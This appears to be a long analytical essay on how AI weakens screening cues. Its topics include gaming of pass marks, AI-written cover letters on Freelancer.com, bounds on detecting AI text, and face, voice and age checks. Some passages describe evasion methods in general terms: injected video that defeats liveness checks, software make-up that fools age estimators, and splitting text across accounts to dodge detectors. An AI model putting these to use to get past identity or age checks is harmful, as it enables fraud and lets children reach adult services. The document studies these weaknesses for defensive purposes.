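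So far, we have assumed that applicants who raise their scores change only how they appear. But a course that raises an applicant's score may also make them better at the job, in which case some of those who climb to the mark deserve to pass. Shrivastava and colleagues show that with a single score, the best mark then lies somewhere from the original mark to the fully raised one, here from 60 to 75. How far to raise the mark therefore depends on whether people climb by improving or only by appearing to improve.

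### When some people are better at gaming

The mark of 75 worked because everyone needed the same effort to gain a point. Now suppose that half of the genuine people and half of the unqualified ones need 2 units of effort per point, while the rest need only 1 because they have better tools or fewer scruples. The first group can raise their scores by 15 points and the second by 30. A mark of 75 is right for the first group but lets in 75 unqualified people from the second. A mark of 90 is right for the second but shuts out 75 genuine people from the first. Any mark between the two also results in 75 mistakes, so the designer can only choose how to divide them between false acceptances and false rejections.

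*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem in general. People in the model differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can improve on it. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, what people display reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. Showing the same cue to more observers can therefore make it less useful to those who already rely on it. If landlords started checking credit scores, as banks already do, borrowers would have more reason to game their scores.

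Their *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works out what a designer should do about this. The designer sees a cue *x*, gives it weight *β*, and assigns each person a result that rises with it, such as a search ranking or an amount of credit. People inflate the cue by *β* times their gaming ability. In the simplest case, where natural action and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, the average squared error is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second comes from rewarding them for gaming.

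| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the weight with the lowest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who expects no gaming does no better than one who ignores the cue. Re-estimating the weight helps a great deal, but the best weight is lower still. The re-estimated weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the available data, so lowering it slightly loses almost no accuracy on those data. The lower weight also gives people less reason to game the cue, which improves the data enough to outweigh that loss. The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is modest, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be much bigger when the people best at gaming the cue have the lowest natural quality. They think this is plausible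 for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

The lower weight requires commitment. Once people have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, the new data suggest 0.74, and an analyst who doesn't know why the lower figure was chosen will mistake it for an error and want to raise it. Competition also makes the lower weight harder to keep. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses business to banks that don't, while most of the benefit of reduced gaming goes to the whole market.

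If everyone is equally good at gaming a cue, no information is lost. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) applies this case to workers who can all buy AI output at the same price and submit it as their own. When workers can't resell that output, employers can still tell them apart, but workers have to submit more to stand out. The most able workers buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before AI. When the submitted work has no value except as a signal, as with much coursework, no worker gains from AI in the equilibrium where employers learn everyone's ability.

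Their result differs from the example in which cheap points made every pass mark useless because their signal has no upper limit, whereas the example's scale stops at 100. Without that limit, raising the pass mark to 210 at a price of 0.2 would again separate people perfectly, but genuine people would pay 26 on average for something worth 30. As the price fell towards zero, the cost of passing would approach 30, and genuine people would gain almost nothing by proving themselves. Similarly, in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, when output is only a signal, extremely cheap AI leaves able workers no better off than the least able ones.

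### When people do not respond as predicted

All of these calculations assume that people know the rule. Keeping it secret may not prevent gaming, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead assumes that people estimate the rule from examples. Secrecy can also hurt genuine people. In the pass mark example, someone who scores 65 and believes the mark is 70 will spend 10 to reach it and still fail if the mark is really 75. Mimics who apply many times can correct such mistakes more easily than someone who applies once.

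People may also know the rule but misjudge how to respond to it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological evidence that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against personal reference points and exaggerate small chances. It describes two ways a classifier built for perfectly rational people can fail. In *over-defence*, the classifier guards against gaming that never happens. If people in the example feel every cost twice as strongly as they should, they will climb only 7.5 points, and a mark of 75 will turn away the 75 genuine people who score between 60 and 67.5. In *under-defence*, people climb further than is sensible. If they act as though passing were worth 40, they will climb 20 points, and 50 unqualified people will get past the mark of 75. The designer can run a small trial to measure how far people really climb,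 and should prefer that figure to the calculated one.

The standard model also treats each person's response as independent of everyone else's. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead models people who look for someone similar who was accepted and copy that person. Copying is especially tempting when a classifier is supposed to treat similar people alike. What each person does depends on which accepted people they can see, so a designer can't predict it from that person's costs and the rule alone. This model suggests that a few visible successes could attract many imitators to one part of the scale and few to others. Imitators don't need to understand the rule, so hiding it offers little protection if successful applications are public.

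Even when people respond exactly as assumed, the best rule may be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for separable costs, but prove that no fast method can always get close to the best rule for general costs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The designer may also need too many examples. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of rules on a single score that is easy to learn when people don't change their scores. Once everyone can change their score by a fixed amount, however small, no finite number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal choice of rule.

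The rules in that construction accept scattered points on the scale, which real designers are unlikely to want. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning stays possible if both the rules and the possible moves can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Pass marks, weighted sums and many neural networks meet this condition. For weighted sums, Shrivastava and colleagues find that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of cues, even when people can improve through effort. For most practical classifiers, then, wrong estimates of how hard cues are to change and how people will behave are probably a bigger danger than unlearnable rules.

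### A ceiling for every classifier

Accuracy also has a limit that no classifier can exceed. This limit doesn't depend on costs, only on how different the two groups still look after the mimics have imitated the cues.

The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures that difference. Any set of possible observations, such as "the applicant shows the cue", has one probability for genuine people and another for unqualified people. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap. The trade-language cue in the running example had a TV of 0.8 (90% minus 10%) before anyone copied it and 0 afterwards.

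*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a classifier ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used the following bound:

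AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from the definition of TV. If a classifier accepts a share *f* of unqualified people, it can accept at most a share *f* + TV of genuine ones, or all of them if that sum exceeds 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first. The highest possible curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the expression above.

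| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most genuine people it can accept while accepting 1% of unqualified ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

The last column is often more useful than AUROC. At a TV of 0.4, a classifier that admits only 1% of unqualified people must turn away at least 59% of qualified ones, even though an AUROC of 0.82 may sound acceptable.

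Sadasivan and colleagues studied how to tell human writing from language model output. As models imitate people better, the TV between the two kinds of text falls, and so does the ceiling. The bound does not predict how well a particular detector will do, since a bad one can fall far short of it. It is also hard to calculate for real text, because nobody can list the probability of every possible essay. However, a working detector gives a minimum for the TV. If it accepts 70% of genuine people and 50% of unqualified ones, the TV must be at least 0.2. A detector's failure is much weaker evidence that the TV is low, because a better detector might exist.

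Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that unless the two distributions are identical, a detector that sees enough independent samples from the same source can tell them apart almost perfectly. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 55% of genuine people's messages and 45% of mimics' messages, which is a TV of 0.1. One message gives an AUROC of only 0.55, but counting the phrase over 25 messages gives about 0.76, over 100 about 0.92 and over 400 more than 0.99. This doesn't contradict the bound, because 400 messages taken together have a much larger TV than one.

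This helps a platform that sees thousands of posts from one account, but not an examiner with a single essay. It also requires that the messages come from one source. A mimic can open a new account every few messages, or write half of them by hand. In the example, copying genuine people's habits in half of the messages would halve the TV to 0.05, and the detector would need about four times as many messages to be as accurate.

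The samples must also be largely independent, and messages on the same subject or from the same template often aren't. If the correlation between any two messages is 0.1, a count over 100 of them is as noisy as a count over 9 independent ones, and a count over any number of them is never less noisy than one over 10 independent ones. Finally, a mimic who learns which phrase the detector counts can use it in 55% of messages. The TV for that phrase is then zero, so the detector gains nothing by counting it in more messages.

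## How written applications lost their value as evidence

The tailored letter in the earlier example stopped separating genuine applicants from unqualified ones once software made it easy for everybody to write. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a letter. On 19 April 2023, without notice, the site gave many freelancers a button that wrote a letter to fit the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it, but the site kept a record, so economists could measure how the button changed the letter's value as a cue.

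### Before and after the button

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined about 5.5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. They scored each letter's tailoring from 0 to 1 by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those of the job post.

Before the launch, workers who sent a more tailored letter were more likely to get a callback (a private message from the employer) and a job offer. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks was 51% weaker, and the link with offers 79% weaker. These figures account for the worker's price, reviews and other fixed differences between workers.

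Only 17% of letters after the launch came from the tool, but employers could not tell which ones. If every letter from the tool is well tailored and one in ten of the others is, then 100 letters include 17 well-tailored ones from the tool and about 8 from other applicants. Two thirds of the well-tailored letters would come from the tool, and employers would have to discount all of them, including those that applicants worked hard on. The true share of AI-written letters was probably above 17%, since workers could also use ChatGPT, which the site did not track.

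The 51% and 79% figures come from a simple comparison of the months before and after the launch, so other changes that spring could have contributed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessor, five weeks before the launch. Cui and colleagues got similar figures when they allowed for a separate shift at GPT-4's release. Tailoring scores also became more spread out, so a one-point difference means less even if the ranking of letters is as informative as before. This may account for part of the fall.

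They had a better comparison for the tool's effect on individual workers, because only those on certain paid plans could use it. They used *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change among workers without access from the change among workers with it, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Using the tool made letters much more tailored and raised the chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. Access increased tailoring 27% less for workers who had previously written the most tailored letters than for those who had written the least tailored, so employers could learn less from a letter about who could write a good one unaided.

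The evidence on callbacks is weaker than the evidence on tailoring. Cui and colleagues call the callback result significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, although the estimates and standard errors in their table imply a 3% to 4% probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large. Workers compete for the same jobs, so part of the gap may come from those without the tool getting fewer callbacks. The letters stayed as tailored as before, but the effect on callbacks faded after two months, perhaps because employers had learned to recognise AI writing. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool helped anyone get hired.

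After the launch, callbacks followed workers' past reviews about 5% more closely, but offers did not. The site lists bids mainly by review score, so some employers may have stopped reading letters and considered bids in the order listed. The share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or completed work did not visibly change, but it would also stay the same if employers filled as many jobs as before with worse workers.

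### Who gets hired without the letter

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied who gets hired, using 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on the same site between 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. Letters copied almost word for word from one of the worker's earlier applications got no credit for tailoring.

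Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an application letter one standard deviation better than another was worth as much to employers as a $26 cut in the worker's price. By spring 2024, it was worth $15. Employers had good reason to give letters less weight, because among workers who got the job, those with better letters were almost no longer more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

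| Difference between two applicants | What it went with before | What it went with after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more word overlap with the job post | 0.49 points more chance of a callback | 0.24 points | Cui and colleagues |
| 0.1 more word overlap with the job post | 0.06 points more chance of an offer | 0.01 points | Cui and colleagues |
| Letter one standard deviation better | Same as a $26 price cut | Same as a $15 price cut | Galdin and Silbert |
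| Letter three points better | 4.7 points more chance of five-star work | 0.8 points, which could be chance | Galdin and Silbert |
| Reputation one standard deviation better | Same as a $28 price cut | Same as a $46 price cut | Galdin and Silbert |

Letter scores varied more after AI came into use than before, but for a different reason. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually produced a more tailored letter. Among letters from the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

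To find out what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which more capable workers can write a good letter more easily. They used data from before ChatGPT on bids, hiring decisions and time spent on applications to estimate each worker's ability and cost of doing the job. When they simulated hiring without the letters, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

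Without letters, employers in the simulation had to rely on price and on visible characteristics such as reputation and country, which explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when price mattered more. Hires fell most, by 24%, among the able workers with the highest costs. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires, so employers were no worse off and workers bore the loss.

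The number of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. A fall that small would be hard to see in Cui and colleagues' data, so it is consistent with the stable hiring they observed.

The simulation and the field estimates measure different things, so they need not agree. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin and Silbert removed the letter completely and held everything else fixed to isolate its effect. In the real market, employers still gave letters some weight. Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed both how well people did the work and which jobs employers posted. The average winning bid fell by about 5% in both the simulation and the real market, but any of these changes could have caused the real-market fall.

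The simulated figures also depend on how the model defines ability, which nobody observed directly. If workers wrote careful letters partly because they had spare time or badly needed the job, then the 19% partly measures a loss of hires among people who were keen rather than especially able. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Both studies end by July 2024, so they record the effects of fairly early tools.

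### When AI makes a pitch more informative

Writing can remain informative even when AI makes it easier to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that the effect depends on who gains most from AI. In its model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and random noise. The evaluator sees only the total but wants to know the sender's expertise. If AI helps experts much more than novices, the gap between their pitches widens and experts become easier to identify. If the boost varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, it adds noise.

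The condition concerns the *covariance* between expertise and boost, which is positive when experts tend to get the bigger boosts and negative when novices do. Let *E* be the variance of expertise, *B* the variance of the boost, *R* the variance of the noise and *C* the covariance. Everyone in the model chooses the same effort, so effort drops out of the comparison. Without AI, the evaluator can infer a share *E*/(*E* + *R*) of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share is

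(*E* + *C*)² / (*E* × (*E* + *B* + *R* + 2*C*))

Suppose *E* and *R* are both 1 and *B* is 2. Without AI, the share is 50%.

| Covariance between expertise and boost | Share of variation in expertise that the evaluator can infer |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.62 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |

In this example, a positive covariance therefore has to exceed 0.62 before AI makes evaluators more accurate. Accuracy can also improve if the covariance is extremely negative, because AI then helps novices so much more than experts that a weak pitch becomes a sign of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

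If everyone gets the same boost, *B* and *C* are both zero and no information is lost, as with any cue that everyone is equally good at gaming. In the model that Cui and colleagues use, the tool boosts all its users equally, but only some workers have it and employers can't see which. A tool may therefore do the most harm when only some people use it, unless most letters come to fit the job post about as well as a letter can.

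Cowgill and colleagues tested the argument in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups and 801 evaluators with relevant experience. Each writer pitched in one field where they had worked and one where they had not, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. The evaluators knew which pitches had ChatGPT's help and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. The pitches written with ChatGPT got higher ratings and were more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure.

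This result is weaker than it sounds. The rise in error is clear on a logarithmic scale, which emphasises changes in small errors, but the average squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The evaluators were also inaccurate to begin with. Half of the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given a lower average squared error of 0.25.

The effects also differed by where the writers came from. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and evaluators became less accurate. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and the typical squared error fell by about 16%. The researchers suggest that these experts could use ChatGPT better because they knew the English terms of their trade. However, on a second measure of accuracy the difference between the groups could have been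 due to chance, and ChatGPT improved the pitches of writers from non-English-speaking countries less than the model predicts. The experiment gives some support for the idea that AI can make a signal more informative, but doesn't establish how often it does.

The design of the task may determine whether AI helps stronger or weaker candidates more. Cowgill suggested to Benzell and Fradkin, in a podcast episode named after the paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that AI often helps weaker candidates most because too many people can already get close to the top mark. A task with more room for excellent work might let stronger candidates gain more from AI. The paper describes an informal test in which a trained artist and a science presenter each made pictures with and without an AI image generator. Both did better with it, but the artist improved more because she could describe techniques and styles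 that the presenter did not know.

*Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University paper, reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. An average score for the whole letter would not have shown this, which is a reason to measure the parts of a cue separately. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written without it.

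Galdin and Silbert point out that AI might also help where jobs are plentiful. An applicant there may want to explain what kind of work suits them and has little reason to exaggerate, and AI can help them say it clearly. On a site with 63 applicants per job, nearly everyone has a reason to appear as well suited as possible.

### Exam marks and the loss of practice

Exams are even more vulnerable to AI writing, because the written answer is often the only evidence of what a student knows. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a 2024 experiment by Scarfe and colleagues at a UK university, in which markers missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. Those answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. If many students submitted such work, a high mark would make it slightly less likely that the student wrote the answer. In response, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants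 has held its exams at test centres wherever it can since March 2026.

AI can also do harm even when a cue still ranks people correctly. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, doing early work also builds skill, but buying it does not. When AI is cheap, the least able workers buy everything they submit and get no practice, even though employers can still tell them apart from the rest. If workers can also sell their output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work, and most of them put too little effort into learning.

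A school in this position might find that essay marks still predict final exam results as well as ever, even though every student now knows less. To detect that decline, it would also need to compare exam results from year to year on a test of constant difficulty.

### Measuring the same loss elsewhere

Any organisation that keeps records of its applicants can make a similar measurement. It needs each applicant's score on every cue, the decision it made and how well the people it accepted later performed. It also needs to score old and new applications by the same rules. Galdin and Silbert chose not to train their scoring model on successful letters from before ChatGPT, because it would have learned what had worked in that market rather than how much effort a writer had made.

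It can then estimate, for each month or quarter, how much better the outcome is for people who score one standard deviation higher on a cue, holding the other cues constant. The comparison uses standard deviations because a new tool can change the spread of the scores, as one did on Freelancer.com.

An organisation should graph how strongly the cue is linked to its own decisions and to later performance. The first link shows how much the organisation still relies on the cue, and the second shows whether that reliance is justified. If the cue is still linked to decisions but not to performance, the organisation is choosing people on a cue that no longer predicts how well they will do. Marking the release dates of new tools on the graph also helps. On Freelancer.com, the cover letter's influence on hiring began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared, months before the site launched its own tool.

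A small employer can't measure how well letters predict performance using only its own hires. Galdin and Silbert's estimate for the period before ChatGPT used 8,185 hires. With 50, the standard error would have been larger than the effect. A small employer could pool data with others, or ask a few unqualified people to fake the letter and see how hard they find it.

Larger organisations face a different problem because they see the performance only of people they accepted. Someone hired despite a poor letter probably had other strengths, so letters will seem less informative than they are. If the organisation chooses people the same way throughout, this affects every period about equally, and the trend in how informative letters seem is still useful. Once it starts to favour other cues, that change may account for part of the trend.

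Reputation is taking over from the letter as a cue. In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, the value of a better reputation rose from $28 to $46 as the value of a better letter fell. Cui and colleagues warn that this favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews and could once make up for that with a careful letter.

The evidence that newcomers have lost out is mixed so far. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, and their share of the applications that employers probably looked at rose from 8% to 15%. However, these figures don't show how many of them got work.

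A site could track the share of newcomers who get a first job and compare their performance with that of established workers who charge the same. If fewer newcomers get hired but those who do outperform the established workers, employers are probably turning away newcomers worth hiring. Tuck School of Business quotes Galdin's suggestion that employers hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest, which would let newcomers without reviews show what they can do.

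## Faces, voices, ages and signs of being human

A freelancer's reviews are good evidence only if the person now using the account earned them. Sites, banks and employers therefore try to check who someone is, whether they are an adult, or whether they are human. Most of the cues they use come from the body, such as a face, a voice or the ability to read a distorted word. Until recently, these were very hard to fake without the right person in front of the device.

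### What a camera check takes for granted

A remote face check compares the face on camera with a reference, such as a passport photo. A match alone proves little, since photos of most people are easy to find. Many systems therefore add a *liveness check*, which tests whether the camera is filming a living person. Passive checks look for blinks, small movements and skin texture. In active checks, the user has to turn their head or smile, or the phone's screen flashes random colours and the system looks for them in the light that the face reflects.

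Liveness checks were built to stop a *presentation attack*, in which the mimic holds a photo, mask or screen up to the camera. Screens leave traces such as interference patterns, and a mask that moves like a face takes skill and money to make. In a *video injection attack*, the mimic feeds video directly into the software instead of showing the camera a fake. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes programs that pose as a camera and either send prepared video of the victim or swap the face in a real camera's video before passing it on.

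An injected video contains no screen or mask for the liveness check to find. The check relied on the picture being an index, because light from a living face had to reach a lens to produce it. When a program can supply the picture, the picture becomes a signal that is only as hard to fake as a convincing video, which generative AI has made easy to produce.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested 15 companies that check ages for adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Ten of them estimate age from a live selfie.

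| How the fake reached the check | Companies that accepted at least one fake |
|---|---|
| On a screen held up to a real camera | 5 of 10 |
| Injected on a simulated phone | 9 of 10 |
| Injected on a real phone with altered software | 7 of 10 |

None of the ten resisted every attack. Four asked users to turn their head or change their expression, and all four accepted fakes by all three routes. Three of the four always made the same requests, so their requests were easy to predict.

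A company counts as failing in the table if any type of fake got through within three tries, so the table does not give the chance that a particular fake succeeds. The companies also only had to decide whether a face was adult, while a bank has to match one particular customer, which is probably harder to fake. Injection takes more technical skill than holding up a screen, but someone who finds a working method can automate it and sell it to people without that skill.

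### Voices and borrowed identities

Voice login compares a caller's speech with a *voiceprint*, a numerical summary of how the customer sounds. An impressionist could copy someone's accent and rhythm, but the sound of a voice also depends on the size and shape of the throat and mouth. A voice-cloning model can learn that sound from a recording and then use it to say any sentence. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get through the voice login on his account at Lloyds Bank. A year later OpenAI, which could by then copy a voice from a 15-second sample, recommended that banks phase out voice login. Cox's test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often thieves succeed with it.

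People who recognise a voice face the same problem. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions still rely on proofs that used to be hard to fabricate, such as a familiar voice or a plausible document. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee transferred about US$25 million after joining a video meeting with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. The fraudsters had built the meeting from publicly available video and recordings. The employee had good reason to trust the colleagues, but was wrong to believe that they were the people on the screen.

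Employers who hire remotely face a longer-lasting version of this problem. In June 2022 the FBI warned that some applicants for remote jobs were using stolen personal details and altered video. In some interviews, the applicant's lips did not match the speech, or a cough did not match the picture. Interviewers can look for such flaws, but the flaws disappear as the software improves.

Impersonation may not require AI. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, she helped North Korean workers pose as Americans in remote IT jobs, using 68 stolen identities and defrauding 309 US businesses. Companies sent work laptops to her home, where she kept them running so the work seemed to come from the United States.

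Many of the cues in that scheme were accurate. The names belonged to real Americans, and the laptops were in Arizona. A background check on one of those names would describe a real person, but not the one doing the job. We can't tell from this case how common such workers are, because prosecutors can count only the schemes they uncover.

### How well software detects fakes

Deepfake detectors, which might recognise fake faces and voices when people can't, do very well on fakes that researchers make in laboratories but much worse on fakes that circulate online. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a detector called DFDT has an AUROC of about 0.99 on controlled sets but scores about 80% on WildDeepfake, a set collected from the internet.

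The fall is steeper on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUROC on it, which would leave a nearly perfect detector little better than guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political fakes from social media and found that several commercial tools did reasonably well on images but much worse on video.

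*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026) suggests that fakes can escape detection without any effort by the people who made them. The benchmark simulated the effects of sharing on clips from nine video generators by recompressing them, halving their resolution, cutting them to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. Detectors based on multimodal language models, which handle pictures as well as text, fell to a balanced accuracy of nearly 50%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates on real and fake clips, so a detector that calls everything real scores 50%, and these detectors were close to doing that. Seven detectors of older types were already weak on the unprocessed clips.

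Deepfake detectors' rising benchmark scores may partly reflect shortcuts. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checked for this by training simple classifiers on the output of general-purpose models that had never learned to detect fakes. If such a classifier does well on a benchmark, other detectors could also do well on it without learning anything specific to forgery.

Even a better detector could produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one video call in 1,000 is fake, and a tool classifies 90% of both real and fake calls correctly. It would flag about 101 of every 1,000 calls, and about 100 of those would be real. An employer that rejected everyone the tool flagged would turn away a tenth of its honest applicants and stop about one impostor per 1,000 calls.

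Companies that sell detectors often publish figures for the growth of deepfake fraud. These figures count what the company's software flagged, so they rise when the company gains customers or its software raises more false alarms, and they leave out every fake that passed. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that detectors have also been markedly less accurate on circulating material than sellers claim. A sharp rise in a company's count is a reason to investigate, but not a measure of how much fraud there is.

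### Guessing age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts how old someone is without identifying them. It seems hard to fake because children can't make their faces mature early, but the estimates are rough. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

That error matters little for a 40-year-old but a great deal for a 17-year-old. Suppose errors follow a bell curve around the true age, with the same spread for everyone and a mean size of 3.08 years. The table shows how many people would then pass at two marks.

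| True age | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | almost all | 90% |

Many services use the higher pass mark of 25, a policy known as "Challenge 25". People whom the software estimates to be 25 or over go straight through, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. As in the earlier example, raising the pass mark inconveniences genuine adults. In the table, nine in ten 20-year-olds need another proof of age.

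NIST counts a false positive when the software places someone at or above an age they have not reached. In one round of its tests, the lowest false positive rate of any algorithm for Challenge 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A site may be using an algorithm with a higher rate.

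Children can also try to look older to pass an age check. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven openly available models, with a cut-off age of 13, on photos of children with make-up drawn on by software. Drawn stubble reversed an average of 21% of the decisions that the models had got right, and 61% in the worst case. Lipstick reversed 10%, eye make-up 5% and a drawn moustache 2.5%. Real make-up might work better or worse than these simulations.

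A model's accuracy on unaltered faces was a poor guide to how well it resisted alterations. Two of the models had average errors of 3.2 and 3.3 years, but on one set of photos, stubble reversed 7% of the first model's correct decisions and 37% of the second's.

Children can also get someone older to do the face scan for them. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), children describe asking older relatives or friends, and a 16-year-old boy recalls doing the scan for his little sister's Snapchat account. Better age estimation would not have stopped him, because his face really was older than his sister's and the check did not establish that it belonged to the person who would use the account.

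### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before that date and again about three months after it. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with at least one account on these platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

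Children most often said they still had an account because the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Another 18.2% said a platform had misjudged their age. The most common way around the rules was to state a false age, which 37.1% had done. Parental help and tools that disguise a user's location were less common. Few children needed them, because faking a cue takes no effort if nobody checks it.

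An earlier update, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that at least one platform had invited users who had said they were under 16 to prove they were older. Face scans are least reliable for people close to the age limit, so 14- and 15-year-olds had a fair chance of passing. Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts, though good practice is to allow no more than five. If a child had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 41% chance of passing and ten would give 65%. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the real gain is probably smaller, though a child can make them differ by changing the lighting or adding make-up.

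The regulator received some complaints about platforms blocking people aged 16 or over, but did not find a widespread problem. This is consistent with lenient checking, which produces few false rejections and many false acceptances.

### Guessing age from speech and behaviour

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, so a company might try to estimate their age from their speech. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested three language models that accept audio on recordings of children under 13. The models estimated that the children were over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some 5- to 11-year-olds to be over 18, and one gave yes-or-no answers that contradicted its own estimates in years. During the research, a provider replaced one model with a successor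 that refused nearly all questions about age, so a company could not have relied on tests of the old model to predict how the new one would behave.

OpenAI instead predicts age from how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers. Keeping up an adult's habits for weeks takes more effort than putting on make-up, and users can't see how much each cue counts. However, many teenagers use the service much as adults do, so some will pass as adults without trying.

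The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people.

The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and objected to giving more personal details to get out. Even a low error rate among adults can affect many people, because there are many more adults than minors. Suppose adults outnumber minors nine to one, and the system correctly identifies 88% of minors but misclassifies 2% of adults. About one in six of the people it places in the teenage version would be an adult.

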